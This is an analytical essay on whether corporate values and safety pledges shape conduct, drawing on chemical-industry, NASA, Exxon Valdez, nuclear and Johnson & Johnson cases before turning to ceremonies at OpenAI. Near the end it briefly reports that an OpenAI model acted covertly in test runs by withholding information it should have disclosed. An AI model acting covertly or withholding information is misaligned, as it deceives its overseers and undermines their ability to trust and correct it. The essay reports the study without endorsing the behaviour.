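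Lawsuits are the closest of the four outcomes to misconduct, and the researchers could not detect a difference in them. Larger companies advertise more values, but they also differ from smaller ones in profits and legal exposure for many other reasons, which complicates the comparison.

Employees' opinions of their managers were more informative. The Great Place to Work Institute, which compiles an annual list of the best American employers, gave the researchers confidential survey data covering 679 companies and 410,521 full-time employees. Employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on this statement had, on average, a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher in one version of the analysis and 0.47 higher in another.

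The gap between those two figures comes from the main confounder, which the researchers call the halo effect. Employees who are well paid or simply happy may give good marks to everything, including their managers' honesty. Let $x^*$ be the integrity that employees really perceive, $h$ the halo, and $x = x^* + h$ the score they give. If the halo also goes with good performance, then

$y = \gamma x^* + h + \varepsilon$

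where $y$ is performance, $\gamma$ is the effect of integrity and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. A simple comparison of scores with performance does not give $\gamma$. It gives

$\hat{\gamma} = \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x^*)}{\mathrm{var}(x)} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(h)}{\mathrm{var}(x)}$

Suppose integrity has no effect, but the halo accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in scores. The comparison will then produce an entirely spurious estimate of 0.40.

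To remove the halo, Guiso and colleagues controlled for employees' answers to a statement that the halo should also affect but that is unrelated to integrity. Controlling for "This is a physically safe place to work" gave the estimate of 0.19, and controlling for "I can be myself around here" gave 0.47. The choice can even reverse a result. Companies with honest managers attracted more applicants for each job with the second control but fewer with the first, although the evidence for fewer was weak. Neither control is obviously right. Managers who keep their word may also run safer workplaces, in which case controlling for safety removes some of the real effect of integrity along with the halo.

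The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a profitable company can more easily keep its promises to staff. The companies had applied for a place on a list of good employers, so they are not typical. Guiso and colleagues say that only a field experiment could prove that integrity improves performance.

An early draft of the research, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), compared the websites with the surveys directly. Among the 197 companies that appeared in both, it found no correlation between advertising a value and employees' view that the company lived up to it. Managers' answers showed no correlation either, though managers are supposed to pass the values on. The draft suggested that companies with bad safety records might advertise safety to cover them up, and gave BP as an example. The correlations for safety were negative, which fits that explanation, but they were too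 weak to distinguish from zero.

This comparison would be the most damaging evidence against corporate values if it were solid, but the 2013 version of the research omits it. It is also weakened by the survey data, because employees' answers to different questions were so highly correlated that, according to the draft, the survey in effect measured one thing. A safety score that mostly reflects whether people like their jobs would not correlate with a promise about safety, even if companies kept that promise.

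The draft also found that companies spending more on research and development were more likely to advertise innovation. So the websites do contain some information, perhaps because companies describe what they already do.

After two decades of research on mission statements, some studies had found that companies with them performed better, while others had found no difference or a small disadvantage. Bart and Baetz (1994) studied 136 large Canadian organisations in *Does Mission Matter?* and concluded that mission statements by themselves may be of little value.

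A later study, Bart's *A model of the impact of mission statements on firm performance*, examined how mission statements might affect financial performance in 83 large Canadian and American organisations. Employees' behaviour had the most direct relationship with financial performance. Behaviour was better where commitment to the mission was stronger, and where the organisation had aligned its structure, policies and procedures with it. Selznick would have expected this, but the study can't show that alignment caused the success. An organisation that is doing well has more time and money to rearrange itself around its mission, and its staff have more reason to believe in it.

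All of these studies also measure success in money. An AI lab is supposed to keep its safety commitments even when they are bad for business, so a mission that raises profits by motivating staff might not improve safety.

### Having a code and enforcing it

A code of conduct is closer to a safety pledge than a values page is, because it tells people what they may and may not do. Unlike a values page, it also raises the question of whether the company punishes people who break it. Two companies can have the same code even if one dismisses offenders and the other has never opened an investigation.

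*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known synthesis of research on unethical decisions at work and covers more than 30 years of studies. Its title refers to three kinds of cause: the individual's character (apples), the nature of the moral issue (cases) and the organisation (barrels). Codes fall under the organisation, and the analysis treats having a code and enforcing it as separate variables.

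*Good apples in good barrels* reports that meta-analyses suggest strong enforcement of a code reduces unethical behaviour, but warns that few studies support this conclusion. It also argues that personality matters, and that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcing a code will have more effect at a company that recruits conscientious people, and a simple comparison between companies will make part of the recruits' effect look like an effect of the code.

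Whether a code has any effect without enforcement is more disputed. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pooled studies of corporate crime, found significant benefits from codes, enforcement and the support of top managers. It treats enforcement and support as parts of the system around a code. The effect of the text is hard to isolate because the three tend to occur together: a company that punishes violations usually has a code to cite and executives who back it. Codes are also now so common among large companies that those without one are an unusual comparison group.

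Kish-Gephart and colleagues were surprised to find that several of the causes they studied predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. The experiment on the ACM code of ethics measured only intentions, so it may have missed influences that appear when people act, perhaps on impulse.

The wording of a code may also affect how strictly employees expect the company to enforce it. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company's Code of Conduct Encouraging … Misconduct?* describes research by Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues, who found that codes written in communal language seemed to go with more rule-breaking. Kouchaki attributes this to readers of such codes expecting the company to be forgiving if it catches them. She thought companies should make clear that they will not tolerate bad behaviour, but did not recommend removing the warm language. AI labs often describe themselves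 as communities with a shared mission, so the same expectation could arise there, particularly among senior staff who helped write the rules.

Misconduct is hard to observe, so outsiders usually have to rely on employees' reports. They can more easily detect a policy adopted for show when its results can be counted. Westphal and Zajac, for example, could compare announced share buybacks with the shares companies actually bought. For voluntary safety programmes, the best counts come from the American chemical industry.

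### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered in the following years. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent, according to trade association figures cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little to repair its own reputation.

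In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme it required every member to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours, with more than 100 management practices in all.

Trade associations' environmental codes have similar origins to many AI safety pledges. Jennifer Nash, writing for the US National Academies, observed that trade associations have imposed these codes only in industries that citizens and governments think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company then has a reason to want the others to behave well while it saves money itself. AI labs are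 in a similar position if the public would blame all of them for a disaster at one.

Responsible Care required companies to set up procedures and employ specialists, but let them choose their own targets. Its pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

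Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

The nuclear power industry's programme was enforced more strongly than the chemical industry's. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had twice given its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The chemical association relied mainly on embarrassment, holding meetings where executives could see which companies were lagging and put pressure on them.

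King and Lenox set out two theories of how membership would affect companies. In the optimistic theory, embarrassment, new norms and shared technical knowledge would improve members' conduct, especially that of the worst performers. In the pessimistic theory, dirty companies would join to hide among clean ones and then make less effort. They could protect themselves after an accident by citing their membership as proof that they had followed accepted practice.

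They tested the theories with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories have had to report their emissions since 1987. The inventory covered both members and non-members, and it began before the programme did. The sample included 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity:

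$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$

Here $e_{cit}$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that facility $i$ released in year $t$, and $w_c$ is the chemical's weight. They based each weight on the smallest spill of the chemical that companies must report to the government. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

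The companies that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known, and to specialise in chemicals. They also polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business. A comparison of members with non-members in a single year would therefore show that members polluted more, but not what effect the programme had.

King and Lenox therefore looked at improvement from year to year. One of their models was

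$\text{improvement} = \alpha_i + \beta' x + \delta \times \text{membership} + \varepsilon$

where $\alpha_i$ captures whatever is permanently different about company or facility $i$, $x$ is a set of measured characteristics such as size and past emissions, and $\delta$ is the effect of membership. They found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement. Michael Lenox later put it more strongly and said that members had improved more slowly than the rest of the industry, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

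Members could still have been getting cleaner. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. If members cut their emissions from 100 units to 80 while non-members cut theirs from 60 to 42, members could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent reduction, and even a larger drop in units, although non-members had cut theirs by 30 per cent. Similarly, an AI lab may report better safeguards each year while its rivals' safeguards improve just as quickly.

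The model controls for permanent differences between companies, but not for changes that happened around the time a company joined. If companies joined when they expected trouble, for example because they were about to expand production or regulators had started to investigate them, the effect of membership would look worse than it was.

### Less safe in one way and safer in another

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with a larger dataset, covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not affect the outcome in any other way. Some of these variables were based on the circumstances of a company's other plants.

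Suppose a company has plants in Texas and Ohio. Regulators put pressure on the Texas plant, and the company joins Responsible Care to improve its image. The Ohio plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Ohio. If the Ohio plant's pollution then changes relative to similar plants elsewhere, membership is a plausible cause. The method fails if the pressure in Texas also affects the Ohio plant's pollution directly, as it would if the company moved its dirtiest production to Ohio.

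Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study, along with King and Lenox's, among those that found voluntary pollution programmes counter-productive. They also cite research that found such programmes quite effective, so the result does not apply to every voluntary scheme.

The same two researchers then studied accidents and found the opposite, that membership improved safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents at work that killed at least one person or put three in hospital (*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). As an instrument for membership they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join and which they assumed had no effect of its own on accidents.

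| Study | Sample | Outcome | Effect of membership | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Improvement in toxic emissions | No sign of faster improvement | Companies may have joined when they expected trouble |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution | Harmful | Pressure on one plant may affect pollution at another |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | Beneficial | Pressure over pollution may also prevent accidents |

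Both results can be true. Responsible Care had separate codes for pollution and for the safety of plants and workers, and a company could take one seriously while neglecting the other. Companies also had much stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment, stop production and kill its employees. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents to the American chemical industry at between $3 billion and $5 billion a year. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people who live nearby.

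This fits one of King and Lenox's optimistic arguments. They expected shared knowledge to spread most easily when using it was in a company's own interest. A manager who learns at an association meeting how another plant prevents explosions will want to copy the method, even without a threat of expulsion. A manager who learns how to cut emissions at a cost of several million dollars has less reason to act, and may have none if membership has already reduced the pressure from campaigners and regulators.

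Measurement could also explain part of the difference. Factories report their own emissions, so if joining the programme led a company to measure them more carefully, its reported pollution could rise while its real pollution stayed the same. An accident that kills someone or puts three people in hospital is much harder to overlook.

It is also possible that the accident result is too favourable. Regulatory pressure over pollution might lead a company to replace old pipes and tanks, and new ones are less likely to leak or explode. Membership would then get credit for a fall in accidents that was due to the regulators. The researchers' assumption is reasonable, but nobody can prove it from the data.

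If the accident result is right, it is the best evidence in this literature that a voluntary programme with almost no enforcement can change safety decisions. It suggests that AI labs' pledges will work best against harms that the labs themselves would suffer. A lab has good reason to keep a promise to improve security or reliability, because it loses heavily if thieves copy its model or its product embarrasses customers. But it bears only a small part of the harm if someone uses its model to make a weapon. A pledge about that risk is closer to the pollution code, and a lab could make it, win some trust and then face less pressure to do more.

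### From self-assessment to certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme after King and Lenox published. When Lenox repeated his criticism in 2002, the programme's reply in the Duke Chronicle was that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

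In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says he thinks effective programmes use outside pressure, from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation, to discipline their members. He thinks they also provide clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. King adds that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

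This looks like recoupling, and it took about 16 years from the first codes to compulsory certification. The programme was written to win trust, but it also gave outsiders a definite standard to measure it against. Critics used public data to show that it had not produced the promised results. The association changed because this threatened its reputation, rather than because it had gradually absorbed its own principles.

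Certification removes one weakness, since companies are no longer the only judges of their own progress. Because of this change, we would need further evidence before applying the results for 1988 to 2001 to the later programme. But means-ends decoupling is still possible, because a certifier can confirm that a company has the required management system without confirming that it pollutes less or has fewer accidents.

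Researchers could test Responsible Care because the law made thousands of plants report the same chemicals every year, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. There are only a few leading AI labs, and they have no agreed unit for measuring the risk of a catastrophe, so most of the evidence has to come from studying particular organisations closely to find out what their people did when a commitment became inconvenient.

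## Case studies of ritual and safety documents in other organisations

### Reviews that approved a growing risk

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets. A presidential commission found that NASA had seen damaged seals for years, and that the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching because cold weather was forecast. Managers under pressure appeared to have broken their own safety rules to keep to the schedule.

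The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view but gave it up, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). Researchers who study wrongdoing in organisations can rarely see internal records, but the commission had made NASA hand over every document on the boosters. Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of these documents and to transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She also interviewed the main participants, but left the five key managers until 1992, when she knew the records well enough to ask new questions.

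Thirteen months into the project, she checked three of the most controversial rule violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. In 1985, for example, after severe damage to the seals, managers put a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year without fixing the problem, which infuriated the commission. But at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review and did not halt flights. A waiver was the signed record that someone had done the review.

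Engineers repeatedly found damage after a flight and at first treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the seals would still hold, and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the deviations as departures from safety protocols, which is how many people use the phrase. In Vaughan's account, though, people followed the protocols while their idea of a safe seal gradually changed.

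NASA's Flight Readiness Review was meant to catch safety problems before launch. It had four levels, and anyone could challenge the engineers' analysis. At the lowest level, people argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the case for Challenger's boosters took up two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. The review was more than a formality. NASA had already delayed the Challenger launch three times, and the booster engineers who opposed it had earlier caused a two-month delay. But the review did not stop flights for a problem that the engineers had classed as acceptable.

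This is an unusually detailed example of means-ends decoupling. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures would probably have passed it. An AI lab could drift in the same way if it reclassified each worrying test result as acceptable after careful analysis, then treated an uneventful release as proof that the analysis was right.

Vaughan studied a single programme, chosen because it had ended in disaster, so her study can't show how often careful reviews go wrong. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, disliked her explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." But she warned in her 1996 book that the same pressures would produce another accident, and in 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia.

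### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

NASA's engineers believed their analysis, but the oil industry's plans for a large spill in Alaska were harder to believe, even when they were written. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The sociologist Lee Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July, collected documents and interviewed about 20 people from the organisations involved. His *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989) compares what happened with the response plan of Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil firms.

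Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of it was maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted that it cover a 200,000-barrel spill. Alyeska added two pages on such a spill, prefaced by a statement that it was highly unlikely.

| | Alyeska's plan for 200,000 barrels | The actual spill of about 260,000 barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Floating barriers around the ship | Within 5 hours | At least 35 hours after the grounding |
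| Wind | 5 knots | Calm at first, but 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No estimate of arrival time | 4,000 gallons in stock, when the job needed nearly 500,000 |
| Coordination | Every agency plays its part without confusion | Officials hesitate to make important decisions on their own |

Some people in Alaska thought the plan was basically sound but that the companies had carried it out badly. The water was calm for two days, and the barge that should have taken the barriers out had been unloaded, which caused a ten-hour delay. Clarke disagreed, arguing that no available equipment could have contained so much oil. If Clarke is right, Alyeska could not have kept its promise however hard it tried.

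Clarke also rejected greed as a sufficient explanation. Alaska's environmental regulator had approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had cut back its ability to monitor ships. Twelve years without a catastrophe had persuaded everyone that the system was safe. When the Coast Guard admiral who later oversaw the clean-up heard about the accident, he first thought it was impossible.

Clarke later called such plans *fantasy documents*. He recalled in an essay for the University of Chicago Press that he thought of the phrase after learning that the town of Valdez had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In the book *Mission Improbable* (1999), he argued that these plans have no chance of working but reassure the public, and the organisations themselves, that somebody is in control. One of the book's cases is the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war, which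 a congressional committee questioned by asking who would be left to write letters.

The sociologist Mauro Guillén reviewed the book and found it inconsistent about whether the plans affect safety. In some chapters they have no effect on daily work, while later ones suggest that they make disasters more likely, because people who trust a plan become less vigilant. Guillén (2001) suspected that the plans do add danger but wanted better evidence. Alyeska once had a team whose only job was preparing for spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team's members other main duties. That is consistent with a plan making people less vigilant, but years without a major spill could have led Alyeska to do the same without any plan.

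Clarke's own book includes disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so not every emergency plan is a fantasy. Planners who expect to use a plan have to allow for bad weather, missing equipment and confused staff. A reader can therefore check whether the scenarios include them. The same check works on an AI lab's plan for a dangerous model. Reports written after a disaster can be fantasies too. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce these reports to prove that somebody has done something.

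### Slogans and ironic engineers

Companies usually use ceremonies and slogans for a different purpose, to get effort and loyalty from staff. The classic close study is Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992). Kunda observed the engineering division of a large American technology company, which he calls "Tech", and combined descriptions of daily life and rituals with long interviews and company documents.

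Tech had grown from a few hundred people to tens of thousands, and its managers wanted newcomers to adopt the hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company that they thought had made it successful. They used trained experts on the company's culture, internal publications and choreographed messages from leaders, according to Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*. Kunda called this *normative control*, meaning that managers tried to direct people through their beliefs and feelings instead of orders. Engineers had a lot of freedom in how they did their jobs, and many used it to work extremely long hours.

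The engineers understood what management was doing, and they accepted the culture while keeping a distance from it. They made fun of the slogans and the presentations, sometimes during the presentations, but still worked as hard as they were urged to. So wearing a slogan on a T-shirt or joking about it may be a poor guide to whether an employee believes it or will act on it.

Kunda gives good evidence that a designed culture can affect how people work and how they see themselves. How much of the engineers' effort at Tech came from the culture is less clear, because projects were also highly competitive and the company rewarded those who did well. The culture also encouraged behaviour that was good for business. The engineers did not face the choice that matters most for AI safety, which is whether to hold back a profitable product when the company's stated values require it.

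### A ceremonial procedure that became real

A procedure adopted for show can also become the way an organisation works. *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), by the sociologist András Tilcsik, traces this change in a government agency in a post-communist country, using the agency's records and interviews with its staff.

The agency had officially adopted a systematic method for dividing up its budget, which made it look modern to outsiders. Its established officials distrusted the method and continued to allocate money by experience and judgement. But outsiders expected to see analyses, so the officials hired people trained to produce them, many of whom believed in the method. As these recruits grew in number and rose to more powerful positions, they started using their analyses to make the decisions, which the officials who hired them had not intended.

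The agency's recoupling came from inside pressure and depended on who held which job, whereas the chemical industry's came from pressure by outside critics. An AI lab that hires safety researchers mainly to make its charter look credible could change in the same way as the agency if the researchers stay and gain authority over decisions. Otherwise, the charter may stay ceremonial.

One agency shows that this is possible, but not that it is common. Post-communist governments were replacing their older officials anyway, and new recruits might have modernised the budget even if nobody had first adopted the method for show. Tilcsik's agency also had little commercial reason to resist the change, whereas a lab's safety staff would be asking it to give up revenue.

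### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies had money at stake. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of what followed. The book describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement after it, with INPO as a powerful force for change.

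The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could hurt all the companies. Chemical companies also have a shared interest in avoiding accidents, but that alone doesn't seem to have made Responsible Care's members clean up faster.

INPO's inspections were much more demanding than the chemical industry's self-assessments. Teams that included staff from other companies spent days at a plant, watched people at work and graded it. The company's chief executive received the grade, and at an annual meeting the industry's chief executives learned how their companies compared. Inspectors and operators shared a professional identity, so criticism came from people whose opinion the operators respected. Rees describes the system as communitarian regulation and devotes a chapter to what he calls industrial morality.

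Companies faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after discovering that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a damning letter, and the company's top two executives soon left. The company had done little about INPO's criticism until the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.

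Performance improved across the industry. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because over the same period the government tightened its rules and the companies gained experience. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits much of the industry's safety culture to stricter enforcement after the accident and to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. It dates the decline of that culture to the 1990s, when a Republican Congress turned against the regulations.

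Other critics doubt that the improvement went as far as the industry and its regulator said. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) used the NRC's own data to show that some safety issues the regulator considered high priority had remained open for nearly 20 years. That criticism is mainly of the NRC, but it also matters for INPO, whose peer pressure relied on companies fearing the regulator. In 2002, after more than two decades of peer review in the industry, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

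The nuclear case is still the best evidence here that a shared professional commitment can improve safety across an industry. It is weaker evidence that symbols can improve safety on their own, because the companies would have faced the insurer and the NRC whatever they believed.

### The Credo and the Tylenol recall

Johnson & Johnson is the usual example of a company that lived by its principles. In 1943 its chairman, Robert Wood Johnson, wrote a Credo that ranks the company's responsibilities, with the people who use its products first and its shareholders last. In the 1970s James Burke, who later became chief executive, began inviting senior managers to meetings where they could attack the Credo. He told them to take it off the wall if they weren't going to live by it.

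In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol was Johnson & Johnson's best-selling painkiller. The company first withdrew the affected batches, then, within about a week of the first deaths, recalled all Tylenol capsules in the country, some 31 million bottles worth about $100 million. It later brought Tylenol back in tamper-evident packaging and recovered most of its market share. James Burke, the chief executive, and other managers credited the company's Credo with guiding the response.

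The results of the five-part test are more mixed. The Credo did not mention recalls, but it ranked customers above shareholders, which was more definite than most statements of values. A threat to customers had clearly occurred, and the recall was expensive. Most of the managers' accounts of the Credo's role date from after the recall, when it made a flattering story. Burke's meetings make up for this a little, because they show that senior managers were taking the text seriously years before they needed it.

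It is harder to tell whether the company would have done the same without the Credo. Burke said federal officials had advised against a national recall, so the company apparently went further than the government wanted. But sales were already collapsing, shops were removing the product, and a report of poisoned capsules in California suggested the danger had spread. Keeping Tylenol on the shelves might have destroyed the brand. A recall also didn't require the company to admit fault, because the poisoner was an outsider.

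Johnson & Johnson handled later problems very differently, although the Credo was still in force. In 2009 the subsidiary that made Tylenol hired contractors to pose as customers and buy up a batch of Motrin, another painkiller, from shops because it might not dissolve properly. In 2015 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling children's and infants' liquid medicines contaminated with metal particles. Another subsidiary withdrew a metal hip implant in 2010 after unusually many patients needed repeat surgery, and in 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims.

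The largest dispute is over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, which tens of thousands of people have claimed gave them cancer. In 2018 Reuters reported that company documents showed executives, scientists and lawyers had known for decades that small amounts of asbestos sometimes turned up in the talc. The company denies that its powder contained asbestos or caused cancer, and juries have decided for both sides. The company tried three times to resolve the claims by putting a subsidiary into bankruptcy, and courts had rejected all three attempts by spring 2025.

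The later lawsuits over hips and talc undermine the idea that having the Credo explains the 1982 recall, though they don't prove that it had no effect. Any company as large as Johnson & Johnson, selling so many medical products, would face some litigation, so a fair test would compare it with similar companies that have no such text. In 1982 the danger from cyanide was undisputed and on the television news. The evidence about the hips and the talc built up slowly, much of it inside the company, and acting on it could have meant accepting blame. A worrying test result at an AI lab is usually more like the hip and talc cases.

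### Conditions under which symbols took hold

In the cases where a symbol came closest to governing decisions, someone who believed in it had authority. Tilcsik's analysts had little influence while they only supplied calculations, and Burke was chief executive when the poisonings happened. After the Challenger accident, one NASA engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." But sincere belief at the top isn't enough, since many of the managers who approved the launch were engineers who sincerely thought the seals were safe.

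Bad news therefore also has to reach the people who can act on it before someone turns it into reassurance. INPO's grades went straight to chief executives, whereas each level of NASA's review removed more of the doubt. According to Clarke, American air safety inspectors go further than either and welcome even inaccurate accident reports, because these can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. In Alaska, by contrast, organisations filtered out signs that a large spill was possible.

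Outside sanctions matter most when the first two conditions have failed. Peach Bottom's managers ignored the criticism until the NRC closed the plant. Alyeska's regulators could have rejected its plan, but they relied on the industry's view of the risk. The agency Tilcsik studied suggests that a symbol can sometimes change practice without such sanctions, at least when it doesn't cost anyone much money.

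These conditions come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are worth looking for but unproven. They also make it harder to credit the symbols themselves. If a commitment works only when a regulator or insurer backs it, most of the effect may come from the regulator or insurer, and the commitment may mainly help people inside the organisation agree on what to do.

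## Ceremonies, slogans and recited texts inside AI labs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was behind the most striking ceremonies that journalists have described inside an AI lab. He had authority at the company, where he led research as chief scientist and sat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The effigy

The Atlantic reported the best-known example in November 2023, in an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. Two people familiar with the event said OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist for a leadership retreat earlier that year. The effigy represented an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue the goals people intend. Sutskever burned it to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. The story then spread through summaries such as Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned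 a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023), which relied on the same two people.

Hao returned to the story in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which appears to date the burning to 2022. The most likely explanation is that there were two burnings. In Mashable's interview with Hao about the book, the interviewer added "Twice" after mentioning that Sutskever burned an effigy.

In the book, Sutskever tells his colleagues that the figure represents an AI that OpenAI built and thought was good, but that turned out to be lying. He says OpenAI's duty is to destroy it. The ceremony is more specific than most because it describes both a danger and a response. But it leaves open what counts as lying, who would decide, and whether OpenAI would really destroy a model that was very expensive to train.

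Milder versions of the situation have since occurred. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had acted covertly in about 13 per cent of test runs, for example by withholding information it should have disclosed. Extra training reduced this to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI treated the deception as a fault to correct, not a reason to destroy the model. Sutskever was presumably talking about a much more powerful system, and he had left the company by then, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise.

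In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. This was the safety decision closest in time to that year's burning of the effigy. However, Sutskever's fear of unaligned AI could explain both the team and the ceremony, and neither The Atlantic nor Business Insider reported that anyone cited the effigy when OpenAI set up the team. On the five-part test, the effigy was not specific enough to require any particular decision, and there is no evidence that it changed one.

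In November 2023 the board, including Sutskever, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless he returned, and Sutskever signed their letter. According to Big Think, Hao's book traces the crisis to a split over how to reach OpenAI's founding goal, which both sides shared. One side thought the company needed private investors to pay for AGI, and the other thought those investors would interfere with its purpose.

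A ceremony that reaffirms a shared goal cannot settle a disagreement of this kind. The letter shows great solidarity among the staff, but they united around Altman and the company rather than the board's concerns, which is consistent with Collins's theory. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because their stakes in OpenAI would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed.

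### "Feel the AGI"

Sutskever also popularised the phrase "feel the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Three employees told The Atlantic that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader and constantly repeated the phrase. He led staff in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, and employees made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal chat.

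For Sutskever, "feel the AGI" carried a warning to understand that the technology was really coming and how much power it would have. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he told his team in 2023, according to people present, whose accounts Fortune (2025) cites from Hao's book. He thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection, though he assured them that entering the bunker would be optional.

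Leike used the phrase "feel the AGI" as a rebuke. He resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and explained why in public messages. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected the news, quotes his complaints that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees to learn to feel the AGI and to act with gravitas appropriate to what they were building.

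By April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote about OpenAI for The New Yorker, the words had become a cheerful slogan on plaques and merchandise.

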